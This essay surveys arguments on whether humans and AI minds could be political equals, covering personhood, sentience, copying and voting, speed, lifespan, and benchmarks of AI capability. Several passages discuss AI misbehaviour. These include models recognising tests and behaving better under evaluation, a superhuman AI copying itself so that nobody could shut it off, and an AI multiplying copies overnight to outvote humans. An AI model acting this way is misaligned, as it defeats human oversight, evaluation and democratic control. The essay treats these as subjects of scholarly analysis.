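His example also bears on equality among humans. If ordinary people would be the equals of supra-persons despite the gap in ability, this supports the belief that people with severe cognitive disabilities are the equals of everyone else. Anyone who thinks supra-persons would outrank ordinary people has to explain why ordinary people do not outrank those with severe cognitive disabilities.

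The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than persons. He regards personhood as a threshold and holds that people owe one another respect because they can be accountable for reasons. In his view, a being better at this than any human would be more admirable but have the same status. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's response to the worry about higher status fails, but offers a different one. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further, arguing that anyone who bases status on respect must accept a higher threshold for radically enhanced persons.

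Buchanan's position faces Arneson's problem, since he needs a reason why the threshold for persons should be the last one. But to make a higher threshold convincing, his opponents would need to identify a capacity that humans lack and that matters as much as accountability. McMahan's supra-persons have more of what humans already have, including well-being and years of life, so his example shows at most that higher standing is possible.

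Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, predicts that dominant AIs would grant themselves special rights and justify reducing humans' rights by pointing to human "feeblemindedness". Even if he is right about how they would behave, this would be no evidence that they deserved those rights, because they would be judging their own case, like the Europeans in Hume's example.

A machine could also win most disputes with humans without having higher status. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), discuss digital minds that could derive far more well-being than humans from the same resources. If an hour's electricity benefits such a machine ten times as much as it benefits a household, and equal benefits count equally whoever receives them, the machine should get the electricity hour after hour. Arneson notes a similar result among people. If equality means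 equal weight for equal interests, "the beings with fancier interests should get fancier treatment".

Other principles could protect the household. On Derek Parfit's Priority View, which Arneson discusses, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so a poor enough household's one unit could count for more than the machine's ten. Rawls's view protects the household more firmly because it denies that stronger desires create weightier claims. He would give each citizen a fair share of resources and leave them to adjust their plans to it. Equal standing therefore protects humans from such a machine only if it means more than counting equal benefits equally.

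### Persons without feelings

Whether a machine could have a citizen's claims depends on what it takes to be a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from Rawls's later book, *Political Liberalism*, which defines a person without relying on disputed theories of the mind or soul, so that citizens with different beliefs can accept the definition. A person needs two "moral powers". The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation and to be motivated by them rather than merely comply with them. The second is a capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, an idea of what makes one's life worthwhile. A machine would need roughly ordinary human competence in both, which is well short of superintelligence.

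Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Understanding and applying principles are cognitive skills. Rawls also wanted citizens who would keep to fair terms even when they could gain by breaking them, and a machine could have that disposition without feeling anything, although acting from principles looks harder for such a machine because it seems to require a sincere inner motive. Testers could simulate votes in which a system was sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether it stood by the same principles. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might recognise the test and behave differently outside it.

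They argue that a conception of the good need not involve feelings either, and give the example of an artist devoted to their work but indifferent to their own happiness. Rawls would not deny that the artist has a conception of the good. A machine devoted to science could likewise use money to buy computing power, and legal rights to protect its research, whether or not it enjoyed the work.

One might object that such a machine would only be following values its developers trained into it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that upbringing shapes human values too, and that people remain autonomous because they can revise those values. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can retrain a system that drifts from its intended values, and few parents have that power over their children. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that philosophers need to do more work on what kind of revision would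 count as autonomy.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that current systems have either moral power. Language models can discuss moral problems well but apply moral knowledge too inconsistently. They are rapidly improving at long tasks but cannot yet pursue a conception of the good over anything like a human life. Personhood also requires persistence, so a model that runs for a few minutes and keeps no memory is a poor candidate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not expect the moral powers to emerge spontaneously as models improve. Developers would probably have to design them deliberately, and so could choose whether to create artificial persons at all.

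If machines did acquire both powers, the authors see four possible responses:

- *Revise* Rawls's definition by adding a requirement of sentience.
- *Reject* it in favour of a definition based on a contested theory of what persons are.
- *Extend* to machines the rights and duties that humans already have.
- *Rethink* what persons owe one another when they are so different in kind.

They tentatively choose *Rethink* because human rules would fit artificial persons badly. One important reason is that a citizen who can copy itself upsets the principle of one person, one vote. In their view, equal standing doesn't require equal ability or identical rights.

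### The case for sentience

Many philosophers would say that a machine without feelings has no interests. According to Arneson, Singer holds that only conscious beings have interests, because nothing can be good or bad for a stone. On this view, a machine that felt nothing would be no worse off if people ignored its goals, however eloquently it described them.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise several objections to requiring sentience for equal standing. They imagine a machine that has both moral powers and then gains the faint sentience of a shrimp through an upgrade. They think it would be odd for so little sentience to turn something with the status of a chair into a full citizen. If standing instead rose with the degree of sentience, the result would be a caste system. Nobody can measure sentience in a way that all reasonable people accept, so machines could never show that they met the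 requirement. And if people kept all the proceeds of such machines' work, they would be offering terms that no free and equal party could accept.

A defender of sentience can answer much of this. In the shrimp example a small change has a huge effect, but Arneson's objection shows that this is true of every threshold, including the one for the moral powers. Sentience could also be necessary for personhood without being sufficient. The moral powers would then explain why persons have greater standing than shrimps, and sentience would explain why their lives can go well or badly for them. Sentience can matter even if it is hard to detect, and a mistake in either direction could be harmful. If people wrongly attributed feelings to machines, they might sacrifice humans for the sake of machines that cannot suffer.

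Sentience might solve the Singer Problem. In *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, Ebert argues that equality needs a property that beings either have or lack, with no threshold, and tentatively suggests the capacity for conscious experience. A conscious machine, however brilliant, would then have the same standing as a human. But conscious animals would seem to qualify too. Arneson similarly points out that, on Singer's view, policymakers should prevent a young rat's toothache rather than a child's slightly milder one.

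Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are more persuasive about law than about morality. A state whose citizens disagree deeply about consciousness has reason not to define citizenship by one theory of it. But that does not show that anything matters to a machine without feelings. If equality requires sentience, a difference in structure could rule it out no matter how closely a machine matched humans in ability, though equality still would not require equal ability.

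### Equality as a relationship

The political scientist Joshua Dienstag does not think equality rests on a shared capacity. In *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality*, he points out that no single quality belongs to all humans and to nothing else. People with profound brain injuries have rights, while computers that can beat chess champions do not. For most of history, those in power did not think being human was enough to earn someone political rights. Dienstag calls human equality "an incomplete political achievement." Following a tradition he traces to Aristotle and Rousseau, he sees it as a relationship, like friendship or citizenship. Nobody can be a friend alone or force someone else into friendship, and a friendship lasts only if the friends keep it up.

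For Dienstag, political equality means really taking part in the ongoing work of making decisions together. He argues that a machine that throws a ball back is not playing catch, because playing catch requires sharing the motives and meanings of the game. When his Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, wishes him a good weekend, nobody is actually hoping he has one. He thinks AI systems cannot join in political give-and-take while they have no values of their own. His test for a future machine is whether people could be genuinely persuaded to form a transparent relationship with it. Fooling them would not count, just as a conman who pretends to be someone's friend is not a friend.

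Superior ability would not disqualify a machine that passed this test. A group that held itself apart from or above everyone else would destroy equality, and Dienstag worries mainly that genetically modified humans would become such a group. The same danger would arise if machines stopped explaining their decisions to humans and settled public questions among themselves. They could do this without having any higher status, and so could a human elite that relied on machines for advice.

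Dienstag's account explains why equality needs continual upkeep better than it explains why anyone is entitled to it. The comparison with friendship does not show why the men who denied women citizenship wronged them, when a person who declines a friendship usually wrongs nobody. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can explain the difference, because they hold that persons have valid claims whether or not others choose to recognise those claims. Women were owed equal citizenship before any state granted it, and machines could owe it to humans even if the machines had no wish to deal with them.

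## Differences in structure: copying, lifespan, motives and understanding

Humans and machines with equal standing and about the same intelligence could still be unequal if some of them could multiply overnight or think faster than the rest could follow. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar write that an artificial person might split itself, merge its duplicates back into one agent, restore itself from a saved copy, persist indefinitely and act far faster than any human. These differences directly test premise 3, the claim that a large difference in structure is enough to destroy equality.

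### Copying and merging

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 humans and one AI are equally able and have one vote each. The humans all oppose a plan to replace the park with a data centre, but the AI favours it. The night before the referendum, the AI multiplies until 1,001 copies are running. If every copy counts as a person, the plan passes by 1,001 votes to 1,000. Real towns are rarely unanimous, so the AI would usually need far fewer copies. If the humans split 550 to 450 against the plan, 101 copies would be enough to pass it.

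In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain why such numbers are plausible. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and hardware makers can keep building as long as the new minds earn enough to pay for it. Population growth that would take humans centuries could then happen in a fraction of a lifetime. Under ordinary democratic principles, a digital supermajority would control welfare payments and the property system, so humans could lose much more than a park.

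The problem is worse if the copies can merge again, because the AI then need not support them after the vote. *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015) describes a being that divides into a million individuals, claims rights for each, including a vote, and later merges back into one. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel calls such beings "fission-fusion monsters". He pairs them with the better-known "utility monsters", which gain enormously at others' expense, like the machine that benefits ten times as much as a household from the same electricity. Giving each individual the same inviolable rights protects the household from that machine, but not from one that divides into ten individuals.

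Copying also complicates promises and punishment. One copy might borrow money and another spend it before the two merge. An AI that signed a contract on Tuesday could restore itself from Monday's backup and not remember signing. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person today is responsible for what they did years ago. This seems fair for copies that separated last week, but less so for copies that have lived apart for decades.

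Copying could harm machines too. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their conditions. The ability to multiply may therefore give machines more voting power than humans but leave them worse off at work.

### Repairing the vote

The forum post *Ideas wanted* asked readers how democracy might survive among "ems", human minds running as software that anyone could copy. One commenter pointed out that giving every copy a vote would force the state to restrict copying severely. Since copies would be useful to anyone rich enough to run them, the commenter saw a huge majority of copies with no vote as one possible outcome.

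One fix is to give a single vote to each *lineage* (an original mind and all the copies descended from it). Shulman and Bostrom mention a version in which whoever makes duplicates must share their own voting power with them. The AI's 1,001 copies would then have one vote between them and lose the referendum by 1,000 to 1.

Having the copies share one vote seems right on the night they split. Ten years later, one copy may be nursing in a hospital while another designs bridges, and they may disagree about most things. If they are now separate persons, each has only about a thousandth of a vote, so none has an equal part in common decisions. It would also be hard to say who belongs to a lineage, because two AIs from different lineages could merge. A developer could also avoid the rule by training a new mind with the same opinions instead of copying an old one.

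A cap on copies would avoid dividing anyone's vote. To show that it need not be discriminatory, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely limit how often people did this, perhaps by issuing permits or making parents put up enough money to support the child. If people would accept such a rule for themselves, applying it to machines does not treat machines as inferiors.

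The cap would have to be low, since 101 copies were enough to swing a divided town. Someone would also have to look inside privately owned computers to enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman think a digital inspector could do this and then discard its memories of everything except crimes. They would also let the state limit the political power of illegal copies. This would remove the reason for making them, but it would penalise each copy for something its maker did. A cap that covered only copies would not stop a company from training a thousand different minds that all supported it.

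The town could also make new copies wait eighteen years for the vote, as human children do. This would prevent an AI from creating a majority overnight, but one that expected to live indefinitely could copy itself and wait the eighteen years.

Separate constitutions would let humans keep one person, one vote among themselves. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise this possibility without endorsing it, and ask whether a human could choose to live under the machines' constitution, or a machine under the humans'. But both groups would still want the park, so a joint body would have to decide about it. If that body gave each individual one vote, machines could again outvote humans by copying themselves. If each group had a veto, neither could outvote the other, but 1,000 humans would have as much power as 100,000 machines. Separate constitutions also wouldn't protect machines from each other, since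 an AI could still outvote the rest by copying itself.

Combining these rules might work better than using any one alone. New copies could share their original's vote and earn separate votes as their lives diverged, within a quota for all new minds. Someone would still have to judge when two copies had diverged enough, and an AI that wanted more votes would have a reason to make its copies look different.

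### Speed

An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person and keeps the same working hours does about a year's work in a week. If it never rested, it would do the equivalent of 8,400 human working hours in that week, which is more than four years of 40-hour weeks. Shulman and Bostrom think that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans if they had enough hardware, because computer components switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. At 1,000 times human speed, a week would contain about 19 years of thinking.

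Fast thinking does not speed up the rest of the world. If a bridge takes ten weeks to design and thirty to build, the AI finishes the design in a day and a half, but the project still takes just over thirty weeks. Speed is a greater advantage in politics, because so much of it consists of reading, drafting and arguing. When a council allows two weeks for comments on the budget, the AI has the equivalent of almost two years. It could submit hundreds of well-argued amendments, and its human colleagues would have to vote on most of them without reading them.

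A council could limit how many proposals each member may submit and set a minimum time for reading them. Neither rule takes away anyone's vote, and both would apply equally to a human with fifty assistants. The fast member would still arrive better prepared, as a rich or studious councillor does now. Limiting the AI's speed would achieve less, because fifty copies at normal speed can also do a year's work in a week if the task divides easily.

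Some rules would have to specify whether they use human or digital time. A one-year prison sentence would feel like fifty years to the fast AI, if it has experiences. Political change might speed up too. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars and revolutions kept their historical frequency but ran on digital time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. In a country that used to have one revolution a century, a fiftyfold acceleration would bring one every two years, or forty in an eighty-year life.

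### Indefinite survival

A longer lifespan has little effect on equality in any one year, but its effects accumulate. Suppose a person and an AI each invest £10,000 at 3% a year after inflation. Fifty years later, each has about £44,000. When the person dies, their money goes to taxes and heirs. The AI keeps its money invested and, without being any cleverer or luckier than the person, has about £3.7 million 200 years after investing.

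As Hibbard observed, inheritance taxes depend on people dying. Governments could instead tax wealth while its owners are alive. They already have some practice in taxing and regulating owners that do not die, because companies and universities outlive their founders. Fixed terms could stop an undying judge or mayor from holding office for centuries. Because these measures reduce nobody's vote, indefinite survival is easier to accommodate than copying, provided that governments act before the owners of the oldest fortunes can block them.

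Machines that could live for ever might have very short lives. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a firm can delete a digital mind and immediately run a newer edition on the same hardware, so economic pressure might lead firms to erase minds often. Many digital minds would then die mature but only weeks old. Shulman and Bostrom think this could give such minds an especially strong claim to resources for extending their lives.

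### The conversation barrier

Hibbard suggests judging a mind's intelligence partly by the number of people it can know well. Humans can know about 200, but he expected large servers to know billions, which would give them great power to predict and influence economies and elections. Two such minds could discuss the behaviour of a whole society in terms that no ordinary human could follow. Humans could then contribute little to the discussion, so they would lose their part in the decision even if they kept their votes.

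This barrier comes mainly from a difference in degree, but minds of equal ability could face a milder form of it. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) borrow the biological term *Umwelt* for the world as a particular creature experiences it. They argue that even if an AI can detect the same objects as a person, those objects may not have the same significance for it.

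Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that an artificial person trained on an enormous body of human writing would probably understand the human standpoint better than humans would understand its own. It could then make itself easier to understand by explaining its conclusions in human terms, as a doctor does for a patient. A patient who learns that an operation fails one time in ten can choose sensibly without knowing any anatomy. But doctors decide which risks to mention, and a patient may never find out what they omitted.

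An explanation lets people check the reasons for a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. Dietrich and colleagues want AI systems that can justify their work to human teammates, but they describe a serious obstacle. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, represents protein sequences in many more dimensions than biologists use, and it lacks the background knowledge to describe those representations in human language. A more advanced system might work on problems that humans could not recognise, and would first have to explain what those problems were.

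People can sometimes do without the explanation, because checking an answer may be much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku obeys the rules. It is harder to check whether a town should build a dam that would flood a valley, since the answer depends on long-range forecasts and on how much the residents value the valley.

Residents could seek a second opinion on the forecasts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Users could ask it to justify each step of an argument or estimate the harm another AI's proposal might do. If it worked as intended, the residents would have forecasts from a source with no stake in the dam, and could then decide for themselves how much the valley was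 worth.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, the philosopher of AI Fenoglio (2026) argues that when people use language models, only the people can hold a claim to be correct or answer for its consequences. In his view, a model produces sentences but makes no commitments, and making it more capable would not change this. If he is right, even a brilliant machine cannot exclude humans from the conversation, because only humans take part in it.

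Fenoglio's argument explains who is responsible better than it explains who is in control. An official who signs a report without understanding it is fully accountable for it but has still left the decision to whoever wrote it. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could put machines in a position to make commitments and answer for them, which a society might be doing if it gave machines votes and contracts.

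The weaker party can be represented without understanding the discussion at all. Defendants rely on lawyers to follow legal arguments for them, and most citizens rely on legislators. In one proposal, every citizen would have an AI delegate that learned their opinions and voted on each bill for them, and the citizen could step in at any time. A delegate that learned a small investor's views could also represent them better than a fund manager who doesn't know them. As Fulay, Demir and colleagues explain in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), many small investors own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf with little knowledge of what they want.

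Delegates preserve citizens' equal part in decisions only if citizens can tell when they are being badly served. A client who cannot judge a lawyer's arguments can still compare results, consult a rival or hire someone else. These safeguards depend on the rival being independent. If 1,000 citizens used delegates built on the same model, one flaw in that model could move all their votes in the same direction. The town would then have something close to the AI with 1,001 copies, although every vote would officially belong to a human.

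Hibbard is therefore probably right that people would lose the ability to check superior minds, but they could still take part in decisions as long as they can choose among independent advisers. They would still depend on those advisers in a way that the most capable minds would not.

### Human-like or complementary machines

Engineers might try to avoid the trouble these differences cause by making machines as human as possible. One argument for this is that humans manage to live with one another even though nobody programmed their goals correctly. People revise their aims when they reflect on them or when others object. Laws, wages and reputations influence people because people have something to lose, and they might also influence machines that could set their own goals and bear the consequences. A machine with a fixed goal would have no such reason to reconsider it.

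Advocates of human-like AI also worry about machines that obey perfectly. Whoever owned a workforce of obedient machines would need nobody else's cooperation, whereas independent robots that earned their own living would buy things from humans and spread wealth more widely. Some advocates would tie each machine to a particular piece of hardware, so that people could shut it down but not easily copy it. Some would also build quantum randomness into the hardware, hoping to make something like free will possible, but randomness would not make a machine's choices more considerate.

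Most of the benefit for equality seems to come from hardware that ties a machine to one body, because such a machine cannot copy itself to win a referendum, whatever its personality. A machine that could make 1,000 copies of itself would have 1,001 votes even if its motives were thoroughly human, and ordinary ambition might tempt it to use those votes.

Dietrich and colleagues argue instead for machines that complement humans. They object to human-like machines mainly on moral grounds. A machine with a human psychology could suffer and would probably fear death, so an engineer who built one to do unpleasant work would be building a slave. They also see little point in building human-like machines, because there are already plenty of humans. There is also no single human mind to imitate, since people differ widely in memory, imagination, empathy and temperament.

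They think AI is useful because it differs from people. Groups of people with varied abilities tend to solve problems better than individuals, and a machine that shared every human bias could not correct any of them. They want machines to resemble people only in being willing and able to work in a team. Such a machine would notice when a problem was too hard for it, know whom to ask, and care about its teammates' goals.

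Humans and machines can work well as a team without being equals. Dietrich and colleagues note that humans can switch off an AI colleague whenever they disagree with it, and they find this one-sided control ethically troubling except as a last resort. They also worry about machines controlling knowledge that their human colleagues cannot recover. They want safeguards against both, and procedures for settling disputes between humans and machines. Their proposal makes the shared work more productive, but whether the team's members are equals would depend on those safeguards.

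### How similarity can do harm

Similarity could do harm through motives and through work. Hibbard expected superintelligent minds with human values to shut ordinary people out of decisions. Bengio and colleagues also worry about the instinct for self-preservation, which is mostly harmless in a person of ordinary power but might lead a machine with superhuman abilities and the capacity to run many copies of itself to make sure that nobody could ever switch it off. They conclude that even ordinary human failings would be dangerous in such a system.

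Motives very unlike human ones are not safe either. Hibbard thought that if a mind were built only to raise profits, its owners might tolerate conduct from it that would horrify them in their own lives, as shareholders already tolerate a distant mine poisoning the people who live near it. So a machine's alignment matters more than its likeness to humans.

Bengio and colleagues use an ecological comparison to show how doing similar work can cause conflict. A predator lives differently from its prey and needs the prey to survive as a source of food. An invasive species lives in much the same way as the native species and does not need it. If the invader is more successful, the native species declines or dies out, even though the invader has no hostile intentions. Bengio and colleagues think AI is more like the invasive species because developers explicitly design it to do what humans do.

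The comparison leaves out that newcomers to an economy create work as well as taking it. A second baker in a village competes with the first, but also needs shoes and a roof. Machines that do the same work as humans are more threatening competitors if they are also cheap to copy and run. Shulman and Bostrom describe how firms could go on making digital workers until wages fell to roughly the cost of running one more. If a machine baker costs £2 a day to run and a human needs £20 to live, the human cannot survive on the resulting wage, even if both bake equally good bread.

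Complementary machines would avoid this only while they remained complementary. A firm that sold AI assistants to human bakers would have an obvious incentive to sell AI bakers next. Bengio and colleagues would instead change the machine's nature, so that their Scientist AI had no goals to compete for. It would also be a tool with no claims of its own, so the question of living with it as an equal would not arise.

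Machines that need electricity instead of food compete with humans for fewer things, but they may have less reason to cooperate, like Hume's self-sufficient humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city.

### Which differences matter for equality

Structural differences vary widely in their effects, though Premise 3 treats structure as one thing. A machine that sees in infrared, lives on electricity, feels no attachment to family and cares mainly about number theory would seem strange to its neighbours, but none of these traits would give it a second vote or power over anyone else. A society that already includes hermits, monks and mathematicians could probably find a place for it.

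Copying has the greatest effect on equality because voting, welfare and wages depend on new people arriving slowly and one at a time. Every remedy either gives some persons less than an equal vote or controls who may come into existence. Differences in speed matter wherever members have to keep up with one another, though rules of procedure can slow discussion to a pace everyone can follow. Indefinite survival matters mainly because it lets a member accumulate wealth and offices, which taxes and fixed terms can limit. A gap in understanding matters most when the weaker members have no independent advice.

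To live as humans' equals, machines therefore need to be countable as individuals, act slowly enough in public affairs for others to respond, and be willing to respect other members' interests, but they don't need human minds. A machine with a very unhuman mind, confined to one body, could meet these conditions more easily than a perfect replica of a human mind that could copy itself overnight.

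## How closely AI matches the human mind, and whether a match could be kept

A machine that cannot copy itself and gives others time to respond may still be far more or far less capable than they are. According to the pessimistic claim, humans and machines can live as equals only if they are about equally capable and stay that way. Researchers have begun to measure how close the two are and how fast the gap is changing, but a match is hard to define.

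### Equal averages, unequal minds

Suppose a person scores 100 in each of five skills: argument, planning, general knowledge, vision and manual work. A machine scores 160, 160, 100, 40 and 40. Both average 100, but few real outcomes depend on a plain average. A council debate depends mostly on argument and planning, and a flood rescue depends mostly on vision and manual work. The table weights the two main skills for each activity at 40% each and general knowledge at 20%.

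| How the skills combine | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100 | 100 |
| Council debate | 100 | 148 |
| Flood rescue | 100 | 52 |
| Weakest skill only | 100 | 40 |

The last row fits jobs in which lacking one ability makes the others useless. For example, an ambulance driver who plans excellent routes but cannot see the road cannot do the job.

The machine would have more influence than the person in a town run by committees, and less in a village that lives by fishing. It could make up for its weaknesses by hiring people with good eyes and hands, though it would then depend on them, and the person could likewise hire a machine to argue.

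Even the equal averages depend on the scale used for the scores. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. If the scores show only who is ahead in each skill, we can square them all and divide by 100 without changing that order. The person still averages 100, but the machine is now ahead with an average of about 129. If we instead take square roots of the original scores and multiply by ten, the person again averages 100, but the machine is behind at about 96.

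Researchers also disagree on what to score. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, mentions a list of 71 definitions of intelligence and sorts the ideas behind them into three levels. The lowest is choosing well in the present. The next adds learning throughout life, and the highest adds much else found in humans, including feelings, purposes and collaboration. A machine could match a person at the lowest level and differ widely at the highest, where many of the items concern how a mind is structured more than how intelligent it is.

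### Current AI compared with people

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

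METR needed the new tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, and by early 2026 even an expanded set could barely distinguish the best models.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours. The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times usually differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

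Work inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates of models' time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Models do worse when the work calls for judgement. METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A computer can check a program or a sum instantly, but nobody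 can quickly check whether a new line of research was worth starting.

Forecasting also requires judgement, but forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In summer 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points a question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

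Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. An AI with 1,001 copies would have many votes but would not necessarily make better predictions.

Forecasting contests also suggest that AI and humans are close in ability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) notes that AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the ForecastBench test. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought the best language models could not compete with the best people. Forecasting skill matters for equality because a town deciding whether to flood a valley relies on whoever can best predict the results.

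Human level means the level of an ordinary adult, and both comparisons use a higher standard. Most adults are neither professional forecasters nor good programmers, so the best systems are already well above human level at forecasting and programming.

These uneven results are evidence that AI differs from the human mind in structure. A person who can solve one of the hardest problems in a field can usually also judge which problems are worth working on, but we can't safely assume the same of machines. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes the mathematical world as in disarray over an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Yet the models that METR tested could not design one evaluation that METR's staff thought worth having.

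Models can also seem more human than they are. In an experiment at the University of California San Diego in March 2025, judges chatted by text and decided whether each partner was a person. They judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real people. A machine that conversed exactly as people do would have been judged human as often as the real people were, so GPT-4.5 fit the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did.

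Johnson, who reported that result for the university, also describes an essay by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues there. They argue that current language models already have general intelligence, because individual humans have it without being perfect or able to do everything, and that intelligence need not follow the human model. One of the four, Leon Bergen, says that language models learned about the world differently from how humans learn, and that nobody has a detailed account of how their abilities emerged. If the four are right, machines already roughly match the human mind in degree, but the way they learned gave them a different structure.

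Motives are the hardest part of structure to measure. METR notes that AI systems typically know when they are being tested, and can and do behave better then. A model that passes a test of honesty may therefore have done so only because it recognised the test. This is less of a problem for an arithmetic exam, which still shows what the model can do at its best.

### Passing through human level

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. If machines count as a match for a skilled person while the best of them are between half and twice as good by this measure, the match would last about seven months at that rate. If the range were widened to between a tenth and ten times as good, it would last about two years.

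The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, though the available data could not rule out a bias from METR giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. It is less certain that the trend extends beyond software. The research group Epoch AI found that progress has sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that other skills may not have seen the same speed-up. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

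The way developers now train models does not single out human-level ability. A model that only imitates human writing has some reason to end up near the level of the people who wrote it. But when a computer can check the answers, the model can learn from its own successes, and a correct proof earns a reward whether or not any human could have found it.

AI also does part of the work of improving AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. If so, machines that reach human level at AI research will help to shorten the time they stay at that level.

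A match could last in some skills. At noughts and crosses, a careful child and the best computer will always draw, because neither can improve on perfect play. Forecasting may have a similar ceiling, since some events are unpredictable for everyone. The forecasting bots' deficit shrank from 20 points to 1.25 and then to 0.26, though the last change is too small to be statistically significant. The bots may be levelling off near the best humans or about to overtake them, but two close seasons are too few to tell.

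An individual model does not surpass people by itself, because training determines most of its ability. A company could keep a human-level model running for decades. The match ends when somebody builds a better model and puts it to work, so people could keep the match only by restraining developers or improving themselves.

### Limiting the machines

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call on AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit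 would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that did not.

This would not hold machines at human level. Altman and Brockman accept that machines may surpass people and want to keep the gap small enough for people to stay in charge, which is a different aim from equality. People may limit machines that are tools, as they limit the power of a car engine, but if machines had equal standing, people would owe them a justification, just as they would owe one to a group of people whose schooling they proposed to restrict.

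The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next one. After repeating this for every token in a long text, the tester averages the results:

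log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average, and a lower score is better. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of one half, that word adds 0.69 to the sum, and if it gave one eighth, it adds 2.08.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other methods mainly harness what it has learned. Prediction might require intelligence, since a reader who can reliably guess the next line of a proof has probably followed the argument. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative abilities when log-perplexity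 reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At that level, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half.

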